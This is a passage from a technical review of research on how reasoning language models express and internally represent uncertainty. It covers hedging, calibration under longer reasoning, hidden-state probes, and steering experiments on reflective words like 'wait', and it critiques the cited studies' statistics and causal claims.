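The full score did better than semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. Its lead over trace length combined with stated confidence was not statistically significant overall, though it was for the four models with full traces. Much of the information about uncertainty in a trace's words is therefore also available from its length. All these figures compare different questions within a benchmark, so a method can score well just by identifying the harder ones.

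Traces without any hedges made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of them had the right answer. The published accuracies imply that about 80% of all traces were right, so roughly 75% of traces with at least one hedge were right. Hedging is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, even though its absence is strong evidence that the answer is right. This result doesn't depend on the models' checks, because a trace with no hedges always has a ratio of zero.

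Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 failures among these traces by hand. They judged only eight to be real errors and attributed the rest to faulty grading or ambiguous questions, which would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they did not check the answers marked right, so their correction could only raise the accuracy, and the original figure is safer.

A deployed system could accept every answer that has no hedges and apply the full score to the others. This method answered 71% of questions with 89.7% accuracy and deferred the rest.

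Hedge counts depend on how a model writes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53.3% of its summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had none in only seven summaries (0.9%), and just four of those seven answers were right. Hedging words also don't always express uncertainty. In the duck trace, the model has already reached $18 and confirmed it when it introduces its variables with "maybe I can represent it with some equations". A dictionary that includes "maybe" would still count this as a hedge.

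### Does longer reasoning improve stated confidence?

If reflection helps a model recognise its uncertainty, more reasoning should make its stated confidence more accurate. Results conflict on whether it does, partly because the studies measure different things.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap in each group:

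ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m. If a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error is 20 points. AUROC ignores this gap. It shows only whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, but the benefit varied by task. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must also have risen by about five points. In that case, calibration improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence, not because the models became more cautious.

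On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, more reasoning barely raised accuracy, and calibration error grew. Mei and colleagues found that on questions a model got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because accuracy is zero on such questions, the error equals the average stated confidence, so both models stated higher confidence in wrong answers. The comparison leaves out questions that the models always got right, where the same rise in confidence would have improved calibration.

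*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also found that confidence grew with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. As its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6 to 21.3 points. This task measures how well a model judges experts' confidence, which may differ from its confidence in its own answers. To explain such results, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes a model's argument more consistent, and the model then reports higher confidence whether or not the argument is right.

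Podolak and Verma's results seem to contradict these findings. They made the distilled 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer by adding "Wait," whenever it tried to stop before using a set number of tokens. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

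The same figures show that the model was still badly overconfident. At that point it answered about 63% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points too high. Reasoning had made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the percentages were still unreliable. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Mei and colleagues, who measured calibration error.

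The results still differ, because confidence in wrong answers rose in Mei and colleagues' study but fell in Podolak and Verma's. One possible reason is that the studies measured different sets of wrong answers. Mei and colleagues followed the same questions, while Podolak and Verma averaged over whatever the model got wrong at each reasoning length. If reasoning corrected the errors the model had been most confident in, average confidence in the remaining errors would fall even if the model's confidence on each of those questions stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because on factual questions 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

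The studies also started from different amounts of reasoning and used different instructions. Podolak and Verma started with no reasoning, and their prompt asked the model to keep reassessing its confidence and to avoid overestimating it. Mei and colleagues started with low reasoning effort and asked only for a confidence level. A follow-up by Mei and colleagues suggests that such instructions matter. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asked how confident it was in the answer. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error, while a request to find flaws reduced it. The flaw-finding request helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but it made Claude more overconfident.

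Podolak and Verma argue that a model has no reliable sense of its uncertainty until it writes out the alternatives. To test this, they gave the model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and measured how uncertain GPT-4o-mini was about which answer would follow. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the original model's stated confidence (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.85). Most of the useful information in the stated confidence was therefore available from the text, though GPT-4o-mini may also have used its own knowledge. But the semantic entropy of the original model's short answers had an AUROC of 0.88 without any reasoning. The model's output probabilities already contained information about likely errors, even though its stated confidence at that point was almost useless.

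## What do hidden states reveal about the decision to reflect?

Researchers can use a model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is right and whether the model is about to reflect. They can also alter hidden states to make a model reflect more or less. But they have not yet changed only the model's internal uncertainty to see whether reflection follows, so the claim that uncertainty triggers reflection remains unproven.

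### What a probe can prove

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. To train one that predicts whether an answer is right, researchers take these steps:

1. They collect traces and record the hidden state at a chosen point in each one.
2. They label each trace right or wrong.
3. They adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible.
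4. They test the probe on new questions.

A common choice is logistic regression, which computes

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. If h = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then w · h + b = 1 and the probe estimates a 73% chance that the answer is right.

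A high AUROC on new questions shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably detect from the hidden state after step 6 of the duck trace that the problem is about food, but that information may have nothing to do with the "Wait" in step 7.

A probe can also predict correctness fairly well just by detecting simple problems, since models get those right more often. Testing the probe on right and wrong attempts at the same question would rule this out.

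A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because it may be at other positions in the trace. Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe on single hidden states from DeepSeek-R1, and it predicted the model's final choice among four options only 31.9% of the time. Their attention probe, which combines hidden states from the whole trace so far, reached 88.0%.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the part of the hidden state that encodes it and see whether the model behaves differently.

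### Why check an answer that looks right from inside?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the candidate answers in a trace were right. The hidden states contained this information, sometimes before the model had finished writing the answer. Using the probe to decide whether to stop reasoning at a candidate answer saved 24% of tokens without lowering performance.

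This compares well with the stopping rule that Kang and colleagues based on the question alone, which saved about the same share of tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that hidden states contain useful information about the particular answer. Other groups have built on the same idea. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues) uses hidden states to verify answers, and MBZUAI's article *ReProbe* describes a method that reads a model's confidence in its reasoning from its internal states.

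*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* also reports that models unnecessarily rechecked correct answers in which they had high confidence. In an extreme example from NYU Shanghai's news article of the same title about the study, a DeepSeek model asked what 1 + 1 equals in math kept raising further possibilities after it had the answer.

One explanation is that a probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong, while a reasoning model may never get a comparable training signal for when to stop. R1-Zero's reward did not penalize needless checks, and distilled models imitate traces that contain them.

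Caution is a less convincing explanation when the model is very likely to be right, because a check then has little to gain.

Another possibility is that the probe detects information the model can't easily use, because later layers may not use it to compute the next token. Or the probe may partly detect easy questions, on which stopping early is safe anyway. The token savings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

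### Does the reflection direction measure uncertainty?

Yan and colleagues propose that internal uncertainty is the main trigger for reflection. They reason that models are more often wrong when they are unsure, so if the proposal is true, the reflection direction should contain information about whether the answer is right. This direction is the average difference between hidden states at the start of reflective steps and those at the start of other steps.

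To test this, they recorded the vector z that each attention block and feed-forward block produced at the marker that ends the reasoning. They then measured how far each vector pointed along the reflection direction d for that block:

p = (d · z) / |z|,

where |z| is the length of z. This gives two numbers per layer, or 64 for the 32-layer Llama model. A logistic regression trained on GSM8K's training questions used these numbers to predict whether the answer was right. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the last token's hidden state in the final layer, which contains far more numbers.

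The table shows results on GSM8K's test questions. The last column shows the F1 score for labeling every answer "right", calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Model | AUROC, final layer | AUROC, reflection direction | F1, reflection direction | F1, always "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.555 | 0.564 | 0.839 | 0.982 |
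| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.976 | 0.975 |

The F1 scores look impressive but are no evidence that the probe works. If a model has accuracy a, labeling all its answers "right" gives a precision of a and a recall of 1, which combine to give

F1 = 2a / (1 + a).

Labeling every answer "right" would give an F1 score of 0.948 for the Llama model, whose accuracy is 90.09%. The probe's score is the same. For the 14-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy is 95.15%, this labeling would give 0.975, almost the same as the probe's 0.976. For QwQ-32B, it works much better than the probe.

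The AUROC figures are more informative, but they don't support the paper's general claim that the direction is "strongly predictive" of correctness. For QwQ-32B, the only one of the three models that is not distilled, the AUROC is 0.564, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. QwQ-32B answers 96.5% of these questions correctly, so if the test used one trace for each of the 1,319 questions, it included only about 46 wrong answers. The standard error would then be about 0.04, and the result would not be clearly different from guessing. By the same reasoning, the Llama model's small lead over the baseline could be due to chance, and only the 14-billion-parameter model has a clear lead.

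Even that lead may have little to do with reflection, because the reflection features come from every layer while the baseline uses only the last one. If middle layers contain more information about correctness than the last one, measurements along almost any set of directions in those layers might beat the baseline. Yan and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions in the same layers, which would test this.

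The more basic problem is that the experiment uses correctness as a substitute for uncertainty, although a model can be sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. It also measures the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, after the model has finished reflecting, so that state can't have triggered any of the reflection.

Reflection could also affect the hidden state, rather than the reverse. On GSM8K, traces with more reflection were less accurate, largely because harder questions prompted more reflection. If the final hidden state still contains a record of how much the model reflected, a classifier could predict errors from that record.

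Trace length could work the same way. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) found that token count alone predicted correctness on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 for three Qwen3 models, with shorter traces more often correct. These AUROCs are higher than the reflection direction's for two of the three models in the table, although the two studies used different models.

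Furuya and Tanimura also tested their own measure of how far hidden states move from one token to the next. On GSM8K, it predicted correctness about as well as trace length did, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. It still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length on MATH-500, so it captures something beyond length. Yan and colleagues don't report controlling for length.

A more direct test of their idea would measure the reflection direction at the end of each forward step, just before the model either reflects or continues. Researchers could then check whether higher values coincide with more disagreement among forced answers at that point.

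### Changes of course in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues used their attention probe's confidence to measure uncertainty during reasoning. They compared it with three kinds of "inflection point" that Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled: backtracking, where the reasoning model corrects earlier reasoning; realization, where a new insight changes its direction; and reconsideration, where it questions what it did before.

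A trace counted as highly confident if the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514 met this condition. The table shows the average number of inflection points per step.

| Inflection point | R1, highly confident | R1, other traces | gpt-oss-120b, highly confident | gpt-oss-120b, other traces |
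|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Both models changed course about twice as often per step when they were less confident. This supports a link with uncertainty, but the abstract contains the stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The published rates imply that roughly 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's came from highly confident traces. The less confident group may also include traces in which confidence stayed at 80%, so the table doesn't isolate large shifts.

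The difference is larger per trace because R1's less confident traces were also longer. By the same estimate, each contained about four times as many inflection points as a highly confident trace. But both comparisons mix easy and hard questions, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

The labels also leave out much of what counts as reflection elsewhere. The prompt told Gemini to flag only genuine changes of course, so it would probably not flag the confirmatory steps in the duck trace. So the result doesn't explain why models recheck an answer that their hidden states already strongly indicate.

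### Which comes first, the shift or the reflection?

If uncertainty triggers a change of course, the probe's confidence should change before the text changes direction. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points from the previous step, then searched the next ten steps for inflection points. They also tested the reverse order.

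For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift in confidence as in stretches without one, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The paper's accounts of gpt-oss-120b conflict. According to the main text, inflection points seemed to come before shifts on both benchmarks. According to an appendix, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU and appeared in only 35% of stretches without a shift, while GPQA-Diamond showed the opposite pattern. The results changed substantially with the choice of window length and shift size, and the researchers concluded that there was no simple pattern.

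Even the result for R1 on MMLU is weak evidence about timing. A trace in which confidence never falls below 90% can't contain a shift of 20 points, so every stretch after a shift comes from the less confident traces, which have more inflection points anyway. Comparing stretches within the same trace would remove this bias.

### Hidden states just before "wait"

*From Emergence to Control* compares the hidden state of the token just before the reflective word "wait", often a full stop, with hidden states of the same kind of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Matching the tokens rules out punctuation as an explanation for any difference. The two groups were clearly separate in a two-dimensional map of hidden states from layer 15 of 28, both in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and in the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B.

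Some separation between the hidden states is almost inevitable in the distilled model, because it computes the probability of "wait" from the states at that position. States that lead to "wait" must therefore differ from those that lead to other words, whatever the reason for the "wait". The map also doesn't measure how well the groups could be told apart on new questions.

The researchers then tested whether the difference affects behaviour. They computed a direction v from the two groups' averages and steered with

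h′ = h + αv(h · v).

The size of the change depends on how far the hidden state already points along v. A positive α strengthens the hidden state's component along v, and a negative α weakens it. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Model | Without steering | Towards reflection | Away from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.1%, 4,755 tokens | 87.4%, 9,458 tokens | 83.2%, 3,716 tokens |
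| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7%, 3,585 tokens | 93.5%, 8,959 tokens | 91.2%, 2,439 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 44.8%, 1,294 tokens | 56.8%, 2,671 tokens | Not reported |

A direction computed from GPQA-Diamond traces worked almost as well on MATH-500, giving the smallest model 86.4% accuracy. The directions also differed substantially from the vector that represents the word "wait", so they probably do more than control the use of that word. But the experiment measured only accuracy and length, not the number of reflective steps or the models' uncertainty. It shows that the direction affects how long models reason, but not whether it does so by making them less sure.

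### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Their crosscoder had 32,768 features and covered layer 15 of both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model.

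For each feature, they estimated

contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero).

If removing a feature lowers the probability of "wait" from 0.60 to 0.45, its contribution is +0.15. Testing every feature separately would take too much computation, so they approximated each contribution using gradients. They averaged the results over 620 traces cut just before the first "wait" and kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

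The promoting features were mostly active during backtracking and checking. The suppressing features were more varied. Some were linked to concluding or restarting from an earlier step, and others to expressing uncertainty.

That last group doesn't fit a simple account in which doubt leads to "wait". One of its features normally makes "wait" less likely, yet strengthening it made the model write "I don't know" again and again in a test on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. These effects may not conflict, because only one token can come next, and a feature that favours "I don't know" takes probability away from "Wait". At a slightly lower steering strength, the model wrote "Wait, I don't know". The feature may also represent the words for doubt rather than uncertainty about the answer.

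The causal test covered all 100 features, but only on that one problem. Strengthening the suppressing features delayed the next "wait", and reversing them made it appear sooner. Strengthening the promoting features often produced only "WaitWait" or similar repetition, so some of them may do little more than produce the word.

Troitskii and colleagues also steered four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, for 100 tokens each time. With the three features that suppress "wait", accuracy was 79 to 84%, compared with 81% without steering, and responses became 21 to 39% longer. With the feature that promotes "wait", accuracy fell to 61% and responses became 45% longer. Features that make "wait" less likely can therefore lengthen the reasoning, which is another reason not to use the word to measure how much a model deliberates.

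### From layer to layer

*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces how "Wait" becomes likely from layer to layer. It uses a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict from that state. The data came from 200 GSM8K problems, on which the two models wrote "Wait" 535 and 1,553 times.

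They divide the process into three stages.

| Stage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Words that the logit lens reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 | "Detailed" or "concise" |
| Semantic pivot | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 | "But" or "so" |
| Overt behaviour | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 | "Wait" |

The words in the top row come from a comparison of two prompts, one asking for detailed reasoning and one for concise reasoning. Those in the other rows come from hidden states just before the model wrote "Wait". Yan and colleagues also found that in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last layer's attention outputs had the largest component along the reflection direction, probably because this layer directly affects which word comes next.

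To test causation, Du and colleagues added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt. In a separate experiment, they steered the control layers along the difference between detailed and concise prompts. Pushing the model towards detail made words such as "but" more likely relative to "so" in the middle layers, and made reflective words more likely in the last layers. Pushing it towards concision did the opposite. In the distilled model, steering had similar effects before "Hmm" and on medical questions.

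This is good evidence that an internal signal can cause reflection, but the signal is about how much detail to give, not how sure the model is. A model can apparently become more likely to write "Wait" just because the prompt asks for a longer answer. The request might also make the model less sure, but the researchers didn't measure that.

The evidence for a chain of three stages is weaker. Steering an early layer can change every later layer, so the effects on "but" and "Wait" could both arise without one causing the other. Researchers would have to hold the middle stage fixed while steering the early layers to show that it passes the effect on. The readings from natural traces also come only from places where the model wrote "Wait", so they don't show whether the same pattern of "but" and "so" appears before ordinary steps.

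### How a network can learn to be unsure

Ordinary next-token training can give a network an internal signal of doubt even if no one trains it to check its work. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small three-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on two million calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

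The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The last number is always the right answer to the original problem, but the researchers corrupted some of the numbers before it. In one setting, they replaced a number in the problem 1% of the time and the first number of the middle step 10% of the time. If the middle step above read 20 − 19, it would give 1, while the problem would still give 96.

After learning the format, the network's behaviour on such conflicts changed as training went on:

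- Early on, it calculated from the middle step, which takes only one operation, and would answer 1.
- Later, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the problem and the middle step disagreed.
- By the end, it mostly ignored the middle step and calculated from the problem, which gives 96.

The network's average entropy rose during the unsure phase and then fell again, although its training loss kept falling. Its hidden states and attention differed most between consistent and inconsistent calculations around that phase. The researchers interpret this as an internal consistency check that appears in the output as uncertainty.

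The unsure phase may be a partly learned solution. In this setting, the middle step causes about nine in ten conflicts, so the best prediction is usually the answer to the original problem. A network that can detect the conflict but can't yet solve the whole problem in one go makes fewer high-loss errors by spreading its probability across answers. When both kinds of corruption occurred 10% of the time, the network stayed in the unsure phase until training ended.

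The experiment shows how doubt could arise in hidden states, but not what a reasoning model does with it, since the network never writes out a check of its answer and is not trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also did not alter the internal signal to test whether it causes the uncertain output.

### Changing the uncertainty signal alone

To show that uncertainty triggers reflection, researchers would have to change only the uncertainty signal. Steering along the reflection direction doesn't do this, because that direction is derived from points where models reflect. Such steering may make reflective words more likely without making the model less sure of its answer.

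A better experiment could work as follows:

1. Cut traces at the end of forward steps and force several answers at each point. Within each question, compare the hidden states where these answers disagree with those where they agree. The average difference is an uncertainty direction that doesn't depend on reflective words.
2. Remove any part of this direction that overlaps with the reflection direction or with the model's output vector for "wait". This makes the test strict, since real doubt might act through the overlap.
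3. Steer at a single point before the model starts its next step, so that the earlier text stays the same. Measure how often the next step is reflective.
4. Force answers again to confirm that the steering changed how much they disagree, and repeat the test with random directions of the same size.

Uncertainty is a cause of reflection if increasing it makes the model reflect more often, reducing it makes the model reflect less often, and changing the hidden states in random directions does neither. If the forced answers disagree more but the model doesn't reflect more often, the correlations found so far may mostly come from differences in question difficulty.

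Planted errors would allow a complementary test. When Kou and colleagues tested the final OLMo-3 model, "wait" followed 73.7% of openings with a planted error and 25.4% of intact ones. Researchers could keep the faulty text but replace the model's uncertainty signal with the one from the intact version. If "wait" then followed about 35% of the faulty openings, the signal would account for about four-fifths of the error's effect. If the rate stayed near 74%, the model would be responding to the error through something other than this signal.
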